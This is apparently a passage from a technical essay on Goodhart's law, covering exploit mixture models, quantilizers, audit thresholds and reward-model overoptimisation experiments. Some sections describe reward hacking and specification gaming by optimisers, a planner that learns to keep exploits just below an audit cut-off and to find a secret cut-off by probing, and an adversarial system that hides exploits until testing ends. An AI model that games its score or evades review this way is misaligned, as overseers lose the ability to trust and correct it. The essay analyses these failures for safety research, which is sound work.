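If value and error are independent, the plans that pass a threshold are never worse on average than plans chosen at random. Dependence removes this guarantee, and it can also undo the benefit of light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have bell-shaped errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. Every error averages zero and none has a heavy tail. But nearly all the very high scores belong to the plans with errors, which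 are worth at most 1. As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches 1 and stops there, however high the scores get. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is 1, because plans worth close to 1 need the least luck and so crowd out the others.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case. In it, the errors again average zero and have the same variance for every plan, but worse plans have errors with heavier tails. Raising the threshold then selects worse and worse plans, and their average true value falls without limit. An auditor who checked only the average and spread of the errors would miss the problem.

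They also simulated a less contrived example, a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The score underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the score and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539.

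Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and ask what happens to the average true value as the threshold rises. In their strong case it sinks to its minimum. In their weak case it stays below some level short of the maximum. In the benign case it goes to its maximum, even though the correlation between score and value among the selected plans falls to zero. (The selected plans then have such similar scores that differences between those scores reveal little, but they are all very good.)

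They find the benign case when value and error follow bell curves together, provided that value varies more than error. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them. At a high threshold t, the average true value of the plans that pass is approximately

t · (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

If a is larger than b, then a + c is always positive, and the average value rises with the threshold. If errors vary more than value does and tend to be large where value is low, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But this score would also be misleading for ordinary plans, so a company could discover the fault from past results.

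Their other example is harder to discover. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and plans with low values tend to have large errors with a power-law tail. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans above it eventually falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. In the simplest version, plans that score above 100 are worth about one ten-thousandth on average if the error density falls as 1/x³, and about one hundred-millionth if it falls as 1/x⁵. Thomas and Kwa's advice to prefer light-tailed errors would make things worse here, because a given large error is stronger evidence of a bad plan when the tail is lighter.

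### A model with exploits in it

Exploits are a source of dependence because a plan's score depends partly on whether it contains one. A simple model with two kinds of plan shows how a high score can become a warning sign. Suppose 99% of plans are ordinary and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The other 1% contain an exploit that adds about 4 points, so their scores follow N(4, 1).

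For a plan that scores s, the odds that it contains an exploit are the odds before scoring multiplied by the ratio of the heights of the two curves at s:

(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × e^(−(s − 4)²/2) ÷ e^(−s²/2) = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(4s − 8)

At a score of 2, the curves are equally high and the chance of an exploit is still 1%. Each further point multiplies the odds of an exploit by e⁴, or about 55, so the chance rises to 36% at a score of 3 and 97% at a score of 4.

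The result depends on how common exploits are to begin with:

| Plans with an exploit | Chance at score 2 | At score 3 | At score 4 | At score 5 | Score at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 86% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 36% | 97% | 99.9% | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 75% | 99.4% | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 23% | 94% | 4.3 |

Making exploits ten times rarer raises the 50% point by about 0.6. If a company fixes most of the bugs in its planning software, a score of 4 may go from almost certainly false to probably genuine. If it then adopts a planner better at finding the remaining bugs, the score becomes suspicious again. A flag with a fixed threshold would need that threshold updated after changes like these.

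Suppose that an ordinary plan's true value is, on average, half its score, as in the simplest shrinkage example, and that plans with exploits are worth nothing on average. If 1% of plans contain exploits, the expected true value rises with the score to a peak of about 1.2 at a score of 2.6, then falls to 0.97 at a score of 3. At a score of 4 it is 0.06, which is less than the expected true value of a plan that scores 0.2.

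A wide search makes this worse because it is almost certain to find the exploits. Among 10,000 plans, about 100 would contain an exploit, and about 50 of those would score above 4. Only about one search in four would turn up any ordinary plan that scored that high. So the top-scoring plan nearly always contains an exploit, even though 99% of the plans don't.

Unlabelled noisy estimates, like those in titotal's second simulation, can cause a similar decline without any exploits. In the essay *How much do you believe your results?*, Eric Neyman imagines reading the results of 2,000 medical trials whose true effects follow a bell curve. When the trials have one of two noise levels, the expected effect rises with the reported result, dips, and then rises again. When the noise level can take any value and is occasionally enormous, the expected effect falls and does not rise again. The most convincing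 result a trial could then report is about 2.8 standard deviations of the true effects, which would still put the treatment at only about the 72nd percentile. A reader would take anything higher as a sign of a noisier trial.

### Breakthroughs with the same scores

The two-group model finds exploits so easily because it has no other explanation for a high score. Now add a third group. Let 0.1% of plans be real breakthroughs with the same scores as exploits, N(4, 1), and reduce the ordinary plans to 98.9%. A plan that scores s is then one of the following:

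| Score | Ordinary | Exploit | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The odds of exploit against breakthrough are

(0.01 ÷ 0.001) × (height of N(4, 1) at s ÷ height of N(4, 1) at s) = 10

The heights cancel at every score, so the odds are ten to one whether the score is 2 or 20. A high score therefore rules out only the ordinary explanation.

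An auditor could still be right to say that a plan scoring 5 is probably an exploit, since the chance is 91%. But the plan is also about 90 times likelier to be a breakthrough than before its score was known, and breakthroughs are more common among these plans than among lower-scoring ones. If a review could reliably tell exploits from breakthroughs, the company would find about one breakthrough for every eleven such plans it reviewed.

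If exploits instead average 5 and breakthroughs still average 4, the odds of an exploit rise from about 2 to 1 at a score of 3 to about 45 to 1 at a score of 6. If breakthroughs average 5 and exploits average 4, the odds of an exploit fall as the score rises, reaching 1 to 1 at a score of 6.8. Above that score, a breakthrough is more likely than an exploit.

There are reasonable arguments for both patterns. Physical limits often restrict real gains, while the scoring formula may be the only limit on an exploit. If one free route in the freight table can make a network look 60% cheaper, several such routes can make it look free. Cunningham makes a related point about A/B tests. A gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a gain of 50%, give or take 1%, probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Cunningham argues that real effects have heavier tails than sampling noise,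 but mistakes in running the test have heavier tails still.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How much do you believe your results?* counters that noise hardly affects the estimates for the best health programmes if a few programmes are vastly better than the rest and the measurement noise is bell-shaped. Someone who sees an estimate ten standard deviations above the average should then mostly believe it. Similarly, Mudd and colleagues found at Meta that the better correction left the largest estimates almost unchanged.

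The scores alone may be unable to settle this dispute. Cunningham shows why, using a result known as Tweedie's formula. Suppose that a score is the sum of two independent parts and one of them, B, follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². If f(u) is the density of scores at u, then

E[B | U = u] = −σ² · (d/du) ln f(u)

An analyst can estimate the right-hand side from a histogram of scores. Wherever ln f curves upwards, as it does when a few extreme scores lie well above the main group, the expected size of B falls as the score rises. If B is the true value, a higher score there means a worse plan on average. If B is the error, the expected true value rises by more than one point for each extra point of score, because the expected error falls. The histogram can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst needs other evidence about whether the true value or the error is bell-shaped.

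### When the score doesn't fit the model

Statisticians have long studied the same problem as conflict between prior information and data. Ordinary shrinkage averages the analyst's expectation with the measurement, however far apart they are. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) warns that the result can be a value that no source of information supports. The manufacturer's 12% is an example, since nothing but the averaging supports it.

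With heavy-tailed distributions, an analyst can discard either the prior or the measurement when the two disagree badly. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) credits Philip Dawid with showing formally in 1973 how this works for outliers. If the errors have the heavier tail, a measurement's influence fades as it moves further from what the analyst expected, and the estimate returns to the prior. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) covers the opposite case, in which the analyst trusts the data and gives the prior the heavy tails, so the estimate follows the measurement. If both have heavy tails, the resulting distribution can have two peaks, one near the prior and one near the measurement. For the manufacturer, this would mean that the plan probably saves either about 5% or about 60%, rather than an amount in between.

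In all these cases, the analyst chooses the tails before seeing the surprising number, and that choice determines which source to give up. This is reasonable if there is evidence for the choice, but otherwise the calculation just restates the analyst's assumption more precisely.

A model that includes both rare explanations can still omit the right one. If a plan scores 12 in the three-group model, the formula still gives odds of ten to one in favour of an exploit. But that score is 8 standard deviations above the average for both exploits and breakthroughs, and each group would produce a score that high less than once in a quadrillion plans. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations in the model, so it can make one look probable even when all of them fit badly. An analyst should also check how often the whole model would produce such a score and, if it almost never would, look for an explanation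 that the model leaves out.

An explanation left out of an analysis can matter even if it is improbable. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found that, if there is a small chance that the whole process has failed, further agreement among observations can reduce confidence in a conclusion even when the observations seem to strengthen it. They applied this to legal evidence, archaeology and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that some analyses of those tests had underestimated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

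In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. The claim holds only if the prior is correct, or at least contains a true hypothesis, an assumption called realizability. Demski thinks this assumption usually fails because the world is far more complicated than any model that a person or machine inside it can write down. Averaging several imperfect scoring rules doesn't solve the problem, because the average is also imperfect and a planner can search for its errors too.

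Demski adds that the right rule may be among those averaged and still have little influence. If it has less than half the weight, the best-scoring plan may do terribly by that rule and very well by the others. Stuart Armstrong, whose more optimistic view Demski was answering, replied that this holds only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential lowers the score very steeply under the right rule, a planner who maximises the average has a strong reason to protect it. Armstrong's reply depends on someone having included the essential thing in at least one rule, so it doesn't help with a fault that nobody thought of, such as an unknown bug in the freight table.

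Demski prefers calibration, which means adjusting estimates until they are no longer predictably too high or too low. This works well against regressional Goodhart, because somebody who has seen many forecasts of 8% lead to results of 5% can correct the next one. It is much weaker against extremal Goodhart, because extreme scores are rare and leave few past cases to learn from. *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up from a research programme on AI safety, points out that optimisation makes this shortage worse, because the best-scoring actions usually lie far from those whose true value the designers know. The manufacturer could have forecasts and results for a thousand past redesigns and still have no record of what happened when a plan scored 60%.

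## Quantilizers and cut-offs on the score

A company with no record of how plans scoring 60% turn out can choose its plans by a method that rarely relies on such scores. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in 2015.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains arrive. People most want both trains to go straight on, which they value at 0.9. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The system values three of the four settings exactly as people do but values the crash at 1.0, so it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single wrong value is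 enough to allow a disaster like this, however many settings there are. They see this as a reason to limit how hard a system optimises.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan that a trusted source would propose. For the supply-chain manufacturer, these plans could be the redesigns that its own staff might draw up. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to how likely the staff were to propose it. With q = 100%, it imitates the staff. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always picking the best-scoring plan that the staff could have proposed.

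Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let γ(a) be the probability that the staff propose plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have base probabilities that sum to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them sum to 1, and it never picks the others. (A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) For every plan, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

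Now let c(a) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

The left-hand side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right-hand side is the staff's expected cost multiplied by 1/q. If the staff would propose a disastrous plan one time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or which plans would cause it.

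A quantilizer also gets the highest average score of any method with this guarantee. Suppose another method picks some plan more than 1/q times as often as the staff would. If only that plan has a hidden cost, the method's expected cost is more than 1/q times the staff's. A method that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must therefore keep each plan's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap because it gives the top-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

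Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* describes the method as cautious optimisation of a score that is accurate only on average over the base distribution. This description helps with choosing q. Suppose that the scores of the staff's plans follow a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, that no plan saves more than its score, and that the scores are 0.2 points too high on average.

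| Share of plans kept (q) | Average score of the chosen plan | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 0.4 | 6.2% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 1.0 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 2.0 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 20.0 | −9.7% |

The guaranteed average saving is highest when q is about 20%. At 1%, the average result could be a loss, and Taylor's version would then do nothing unless a larger q guaranteed a gain. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the hidden cost is in the plans that the quantilizer favours, so the actual saving would usually be higher.

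The best q depends on the average overestimate, which the company may not know. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar setting for language models, which controls how strongly a system selects among candidate answers. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise and then fall after a point the paper calls the hacking threshold. It may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, so a few trials at mild settings are a poor guide to what happens at strong ones.

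A company could approximate a quantilizer by collecting 1,000 plans from its staff and picking one of the top 100 at random. Taking the best of n plans gives a similar guarantee. The chosen plan's harm can't exceed the total harm of all n plans, so its expected harm is at most n times that of an average staff plan.

### Three rules on the same plans

A quantilizer limits the search before anyone looks at a particular plan. If it picks from the top tenth of plans, it will still take one from the top hundredth one time in ten, and nobody will review it. A flag sends a plan to an auditor after the search has produced it, so it doesn't stop the planner from finding exploits.

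The earlier mixture model shows how much the choice of q matters. In that model, 99% of plans are ordinary and have N(0, 1) scores, while 1% contain an exploit and have N(4, 1) scores. As before, an ordinary plan is worth half its score on average, and a plan with an exploit is worth nothing.

| Rule | Chance of picking an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best of 10,000 plans | over 99.9% | about 0 |
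| Pick at random from the top 1% | 85% | 0.24 |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Pick from the top 10%, leaving out the top 1% | 1.6% | 0.87 |

The top 1% begins at a score of about 2.96. About 85% of exploits score above that, but only about 0.15% of ordinary plans do, so most of the plans in the top 1% are exploits. The top 10% contains nearly all the exploits and nine times as many ordinary plans. When q is 10%, the guarantee allows exploits to be up to ten times as common as in the base distribution, and here they are almost that common. When q is 1%, the guarantee gives no protection, because it allows a 100% chance of an exploit.

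So q has to be much larger than the share of exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reached a similar condition for an agent that learns from rewards, some of which are falsely high. Their agent picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ. If there are N such states, and m of them are corrupt and worth nothing, its average true reward is at least δ · (1 − m/N). With 10 corrupt states among 1,000, that is at least 99% of δ. But among 10,000 plans from the mixture, about 84 exploits and only 13 ordinary plans would score above 3, so a random choice among those would usually be an exploit.

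### Leaving out the very top

The safest rule in the table is to skip the top 1% and pick from the next 9%. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says this is probably a good idea, but that nobody can prove it helps without further assumptions about the scores or the base distribution.

Trimming the top 1% also slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee. The rule now chooses from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so it can pick a plan up to 11.1 times as often as the staff would. Trimming helps in the mixture because most of the exploits are in the top 1%, but it makes things worse if the hidden harms lie just below the top. If 3% of plans contained exploits instead of 1%, many would remain after the trim, and the chance of picking one would be 22%.

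Someone who trusts the mixture model could do better still by picking a plan that scores about 2.6, where the expected true value peaks at about 1.2. Random choice is useful when nobody knows which plans have hidden harms, because a deliberately chosen plan might have all of them.

Trimming also discards breakthroughs. In the version of the model where 0.1% of plans are breakthroughs with the same scores as exploits, the top 1% of plans contains 82% of the breakthroughs. Trimming that 1% lowers the chance of picking an exploit from 10% to 2%, but also lowers the chance of picking a breakthrough from 1% to 0.2%. Trimming is worthwhile unless the benefit of a breakthrough is more than about ten times the harm from an exploit. If an auditor can tell breakthroughs from exploits, reviewing the trimmed plans may be better than discarding them.

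### When a review is worth its cost

A company that uses a flag has to decide how high a score should trigger it. Suppose planners submit plans from the two-group mixture one at a time, and the company adopts each plan unless a review finds an exploit. A review costs 5 and always finds an exploit if there is one. Adopting an exploit loses 100. A review is then worthwhile when

chance of an exploit × 100 > 5

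or when the chance is above 5%, which is odds of 5 to 95. In the mixture, the odds at score s are (1/99) · e^(4s − 8). Setting the two equal gives

s = 2 + ¼ · ln(99 × 5 ÷ 95) ≈ 2.4

| Policy | Plans reviewed | Exploits caught | Average cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Review scores above 2.4 | 1.7% | 94% | 0.14 |
| Review everything | 100% | 100% | 5.00 |

About 45% of the flagged plans are ordinary, which is acceptable because, at these prices, it is worth reviewing up to 19 ordinary plans to catch one exploit. Raising the cut-off until nearly every flag was correct would let more exploits through and cost more overall.

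The cut-off is not very sensitive to the loss. If an exploit caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the cut-off would fall only to 1.8, though the company would then review 4.4% of plans. If exploits were ten times rarer, the cut-off would rise to 3.0.

The auditors' ability to find exploits matters more. If a review finds only a fraction d of exploits, it is worthwhile when the chance of an exploit × d × 100 > 5. With d = 50%, the cut-off on the score rises to 2.6. With d = 5% or less, no score justifies a review, even if the plan is certain to contain an exploit. An auditor who sometimes rejects good plans causes a further loss, which is largest where breakthroughs are common among the high scores.

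The calculation assumes that the company sees plans one at a time. If the planner searches 10,000 plans and submits the winner, the winner will virtually always score above 2.4, and the rule amounts to reviewing every winner. That's still worth 5, since the plan almost certainly contains an exploit. But if the auditor rejects it and moves down the ranking, about 55 more exploits may turn up before the first ordinary plan, and reviewing them all would cost more than the loss the company wanted to avoid. (A real auditor might do better, because correcting one free route in the freight table could remove dozens of exploits at once.)

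The company could combine the two methods by picking a plan at random from the top 10%, having the auditor review it if it scores above 2.4, and picking again if the auditor finds an exploit. It would then need about one review for every five plans it adopted, and about 0.6% of the adopted plans would contain an exploit.

### Where a safe base distribution comes from

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it protects against exploits only if they are rare in that distribution. Suppose the manufacturer used its software's 10,000 plans as the base instead of its staff's ideas. The guarantee would still hold, but if the software had already filled the list with exploits, a limit of ten times the list's rate of exploits would not be reassuring.

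Sampling can't easily show that a base distribution is safe, either. If one staff plan in 1,000 contains an exploit, a check of 100 random plans will find none about 90% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models that developers train to score highly with an automated judge. The judge may rate typical answers correctly but overrate a few rare ones, and training then makes those rare answers common.

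Experts can correct the judge by labelling some answers. To choose which ones, Dandapanthula and colleagues start from the answers that a model would give after training against the uncorrected judge, and give extra weight to the less likely ones. Suppose, in their simplest model, that the judge overrates 100 kinds of bad answer with a combined probability of 0.1%. Their bounds imply that labelling about 1,500 answers chosen this way would find every kind with 95% probability, while labelling 70,000 ordinary answers would very probably miss some. They also tried the method on drafting clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Corrections based on the specially chosen answers reduced exploitation of the judge, which persisted when the corrections were based on ordinary answers.

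This supports reviewing the plans a search finds instead of a random sample of ordinary plans. It is less encouraging for quantilizers, because their guarantee depends on a claim about rare plans that an ordinary sample would seldom contain.

A language model could supply the base distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn imagines asking a model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would carry out a task. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good. Even if it doesn't, a single answer is no better than a good person's. Asking for many answers and keeping the best makes the plan more powerful, but it also favours answers the model was unlikely to give. The chosen answer might be one that a biologist would write on the best day of their life, or one that a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be a biologist.

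Jermyn also objects to the amount of computing power needed. Reaching the top one in 1,000 answers takes about 1,000 attempts, and Jermyn suspects that the computing power would be better used on a larger model.

One commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a direct optimiser, not safer than the model it draws from. They suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid generating so many each time, and were more worried that the original training data might be unsafe. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The proof needs a limit only on the average hidden cost in the base distribution, but that average is also hard to know if a few very rare plans could have enormous hidden costs.

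The strength of Jermyn's objection depends on the task. If the manufacturer would be happy with a saving of 8%, its staff propose such plans often enough for a quantilizer with a large q to find one. Plans that cure a disease no researcher has been able to cure may be so rare in the base distribution that q would have to be tiny, making the guarantee too weak to help.

### When a plan may be better than its score

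The proof also assumed that hidden costs are never negative, so a plan can be worse than its score but not better. Carey (2019) dropped this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If hidden benefits have an upper limit, a quantilizer still offers the best guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either choosing the highest-scoring plan or imitating the base distribution. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

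An example shows why quantilizers fail in the last case. Suppose the staff are equally likely to propose either of two plans: a low-scoring one with a hidden benefit of a billion dollars, and a high-scoring one with a hidden cost of a billion dollars. On average, the two cancel out. A quantilizer with q = 10% picks the harmful plan ten times as often as the staff would and never picks the beneficial one.

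Carey then used recordings of people playing to compare quantilizers with imitators and optimisers in three simulated tasks. The score shown to the systems was flawed in each task. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the optimiser parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it collected points indefinitely.

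Quantilizers got better true results than the optimisers in all three tasks. But only the one that copied the top 1% of hopping attempts clearly beat plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Sample size may partly explain the pinball result, since only 380 games were recorded and the top 1% is about four games. The results are evidence that limiting optimisation helps when the score is badly flawed, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing is better than not optimising at all.

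### Repeated choices

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's original paper, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions in a row and picks each action from the top 10% of what a person might do. If the hidden harms of the separate actions add up, the expected total is still at most ten times a person's. But harm may depend on the whole sequence, as when 100 harmless-looking purchases together give someone control of a market. The system could be up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a person to carry out a particular sequence.

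The system could instead rank whole sequences and pick one from the top 10%, which restores the factor of ten but greatly reduces performance. If a sequence has 100 actions and each action's score independently follows N(0, 1), picking every action from its own top 10% gives an average total of about 175, while picking a whole sequence from the top 10% of sequences gives about 17.5.

A quantilizer might also build a system that isn't a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or creates other agents. MIRI's answer is that building an unrestricted optimiser would be very unlikely under a sensible base distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This is convincing for a system that copies factory planners, but less so for one that copies AI engineers, because building optimisers is part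 of their job. *Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure, so the people running the system will be tempted to keep lowering it.

### Aiming at a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores, up to a point. Aspiration-based designs, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists among related proposals, give a system a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. The manufacturer might ask for an 8% saving. The system would then choose among the many plans that meet that target by separate safety criteria, such as how much of the network a plan changes or how much control it gives the system.

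The designers don't recommend choosing at random among the plans that meet the target, because harmful ones might not be rare enough. Their approach therefore depends on the safety criteria, which someone has to write down and may get wrong.

In the mixture model, a modest target works well even without such criteria. Plans that score 2 have an average true value of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for a random choice from the top 10%, and only 1% of them contain exploits. The company still needs to know roughly which scores it can trust, but its past results are more likely to include plans that scored 2 than plans that scored 5.

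Critics object that a limited goal can still cause serious conflict, because a system that wants to make only a few trillion paperclips may have reason to stop people from interfering. The designers agree that a limited goal isn't enough for safety. They suggest that powerful systems should also reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps with a human jury approving their plans.

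### When the planner adapts to the cut-off

The review threshold of 2.4 depends on the assumption that exploits will keep the same scores after the company introduces the threshold. A planner that learns from its results will change those scores. Suppose training rewards the planner with the score of every plan the company adopts, and an auditor rejects any exploit that scores above 2.4. Suppose also that the planner can choose how much an exploit adds to a score, for example by sending more or less freight down the free route.

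A higher score earns a higher reward until the score reaches 2.4. Just above that, the auditor rejects the plan and the reward drops to zero. Training makes the more rewarding behaviour more frequent, so the planner increasingly produces plans that score just below 2.4. This can happen without the planner understanding the rule or intending to evade it.

If every exploit moves to a score between 2.3 and 2.4, the flag catches none of them. The company still reviews the 0.8% of plans that score above the cut-off, all of which are ordinary. The chance that a plan just below the cut-off is an exploit rises from about 4% to 80%. An auditor who plotted the scores would see a spike there, at least until the planner learned to spread its exploits out.

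Adaptation to the cut-off can still make the exploits less harmful. A plan that sends a fifth as much freight down the free route will probably lose less money when the route turns out not to be free. The cut-off is less useful if the harm doesn't depend on the score. For example, a plan that shuts down a safety system is just as dangerous whether its predicted saving is 19% or 60%.

Honest planners have a similar incentive if a review brings delay or a risk of wrongful rejection. A planner who has found a real saving of 60% might submit a smaller version that scores 19%, and the company would lose most of the saving without knowing about it.

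Keeping the cut-off secret helps only briefly. If a planner knows that the cut-off lies between 0 and 10, and learns after each submission whether the plan went to review, it can halve the range each time. Ten submissions are enough to find the cut-off to within 0.01.

Random reviews below the cut-off are harder to avoid. Suppose an exploit that slips through earns the planner 2.4, a discovered one costs it 20, and an honest plan earns 0 on average. If the company reviews a fraction r of these plans, an exploit is a bad bet for the planner when

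(1 − r) · 2.4 < r · 20

or when r is above about 11%. At 5 per review, this would cost the company about 0.57 per plan, including the reviews above the cut-off. That is four times as much as the fixed cut-off seemed to cost before the planner adapted, but less than the 1.04 per plan that the company would lose if the exploits moved below the cut-off and nobody looked there.

The sum assumes that the auditor recognises every exploit. If the auditor misses some, training against random reviews rewards those too. A planner with its own goals may not show its exploits during training, because an adversary has reason to wait until the testing is over, as *Embedded Agency* notes. A clean record under random review is then weaker evidence about what the planner will do once the reviews stop.

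## Experiments that raise a score and measure real quality

The mixture model led to clear advice about cut-offs because its assumptions included how exploits and ordinary plans score. A real company has to find out where its scores stop being reliable. Researchers study this by optimising a system harder and harder against an easily computed but flawed score, while grading its output with a better measure that is not used in the optimisation. If the better measure starts to fall while the score keeps rising, they have found the point where the score stops being reliable.

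An auditor usually has the score but not the measure of real quality, so these experiments help an auditor most if the score alone would have revealed the turning point.

### The gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, using versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, then used the labels to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

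They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n selection. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far each method had moved the system from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) is its probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

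This is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system favours answers that used to be rare.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times likelier selection makes that answer. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n,

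KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Taking the best of 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives 10.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. At d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers, the search does no better than a single random answer. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the gold scores of searches of up to 60,000.

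The small models' own scores were hard to fit with any formula, but they kept climbing, roughly in proportion to d, after the gold score had turned down. An auditor would have needed the gold score to see the peak, but could have forecast it using gold scores from earlier runs. This is because β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

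Reinforcement learning used far more KL than the other method to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit set for one method would not suit the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score. This is modest evidence that a cut-off on the small model's score could transfer between methods better than a cut-off on KL, although somebody would first have to use the gold score to set it.

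The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the better measure of quality and found that the formula fit the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of such training, did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

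### How wide a search the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand a wider search. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain from optimisation is at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

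Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data provide no basis for preferring any others. The best possible choice is therefore the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, so the earlier limit of √(2 ln n) on the best of n bell-shaped draws applies, with n ≈ 2pM.

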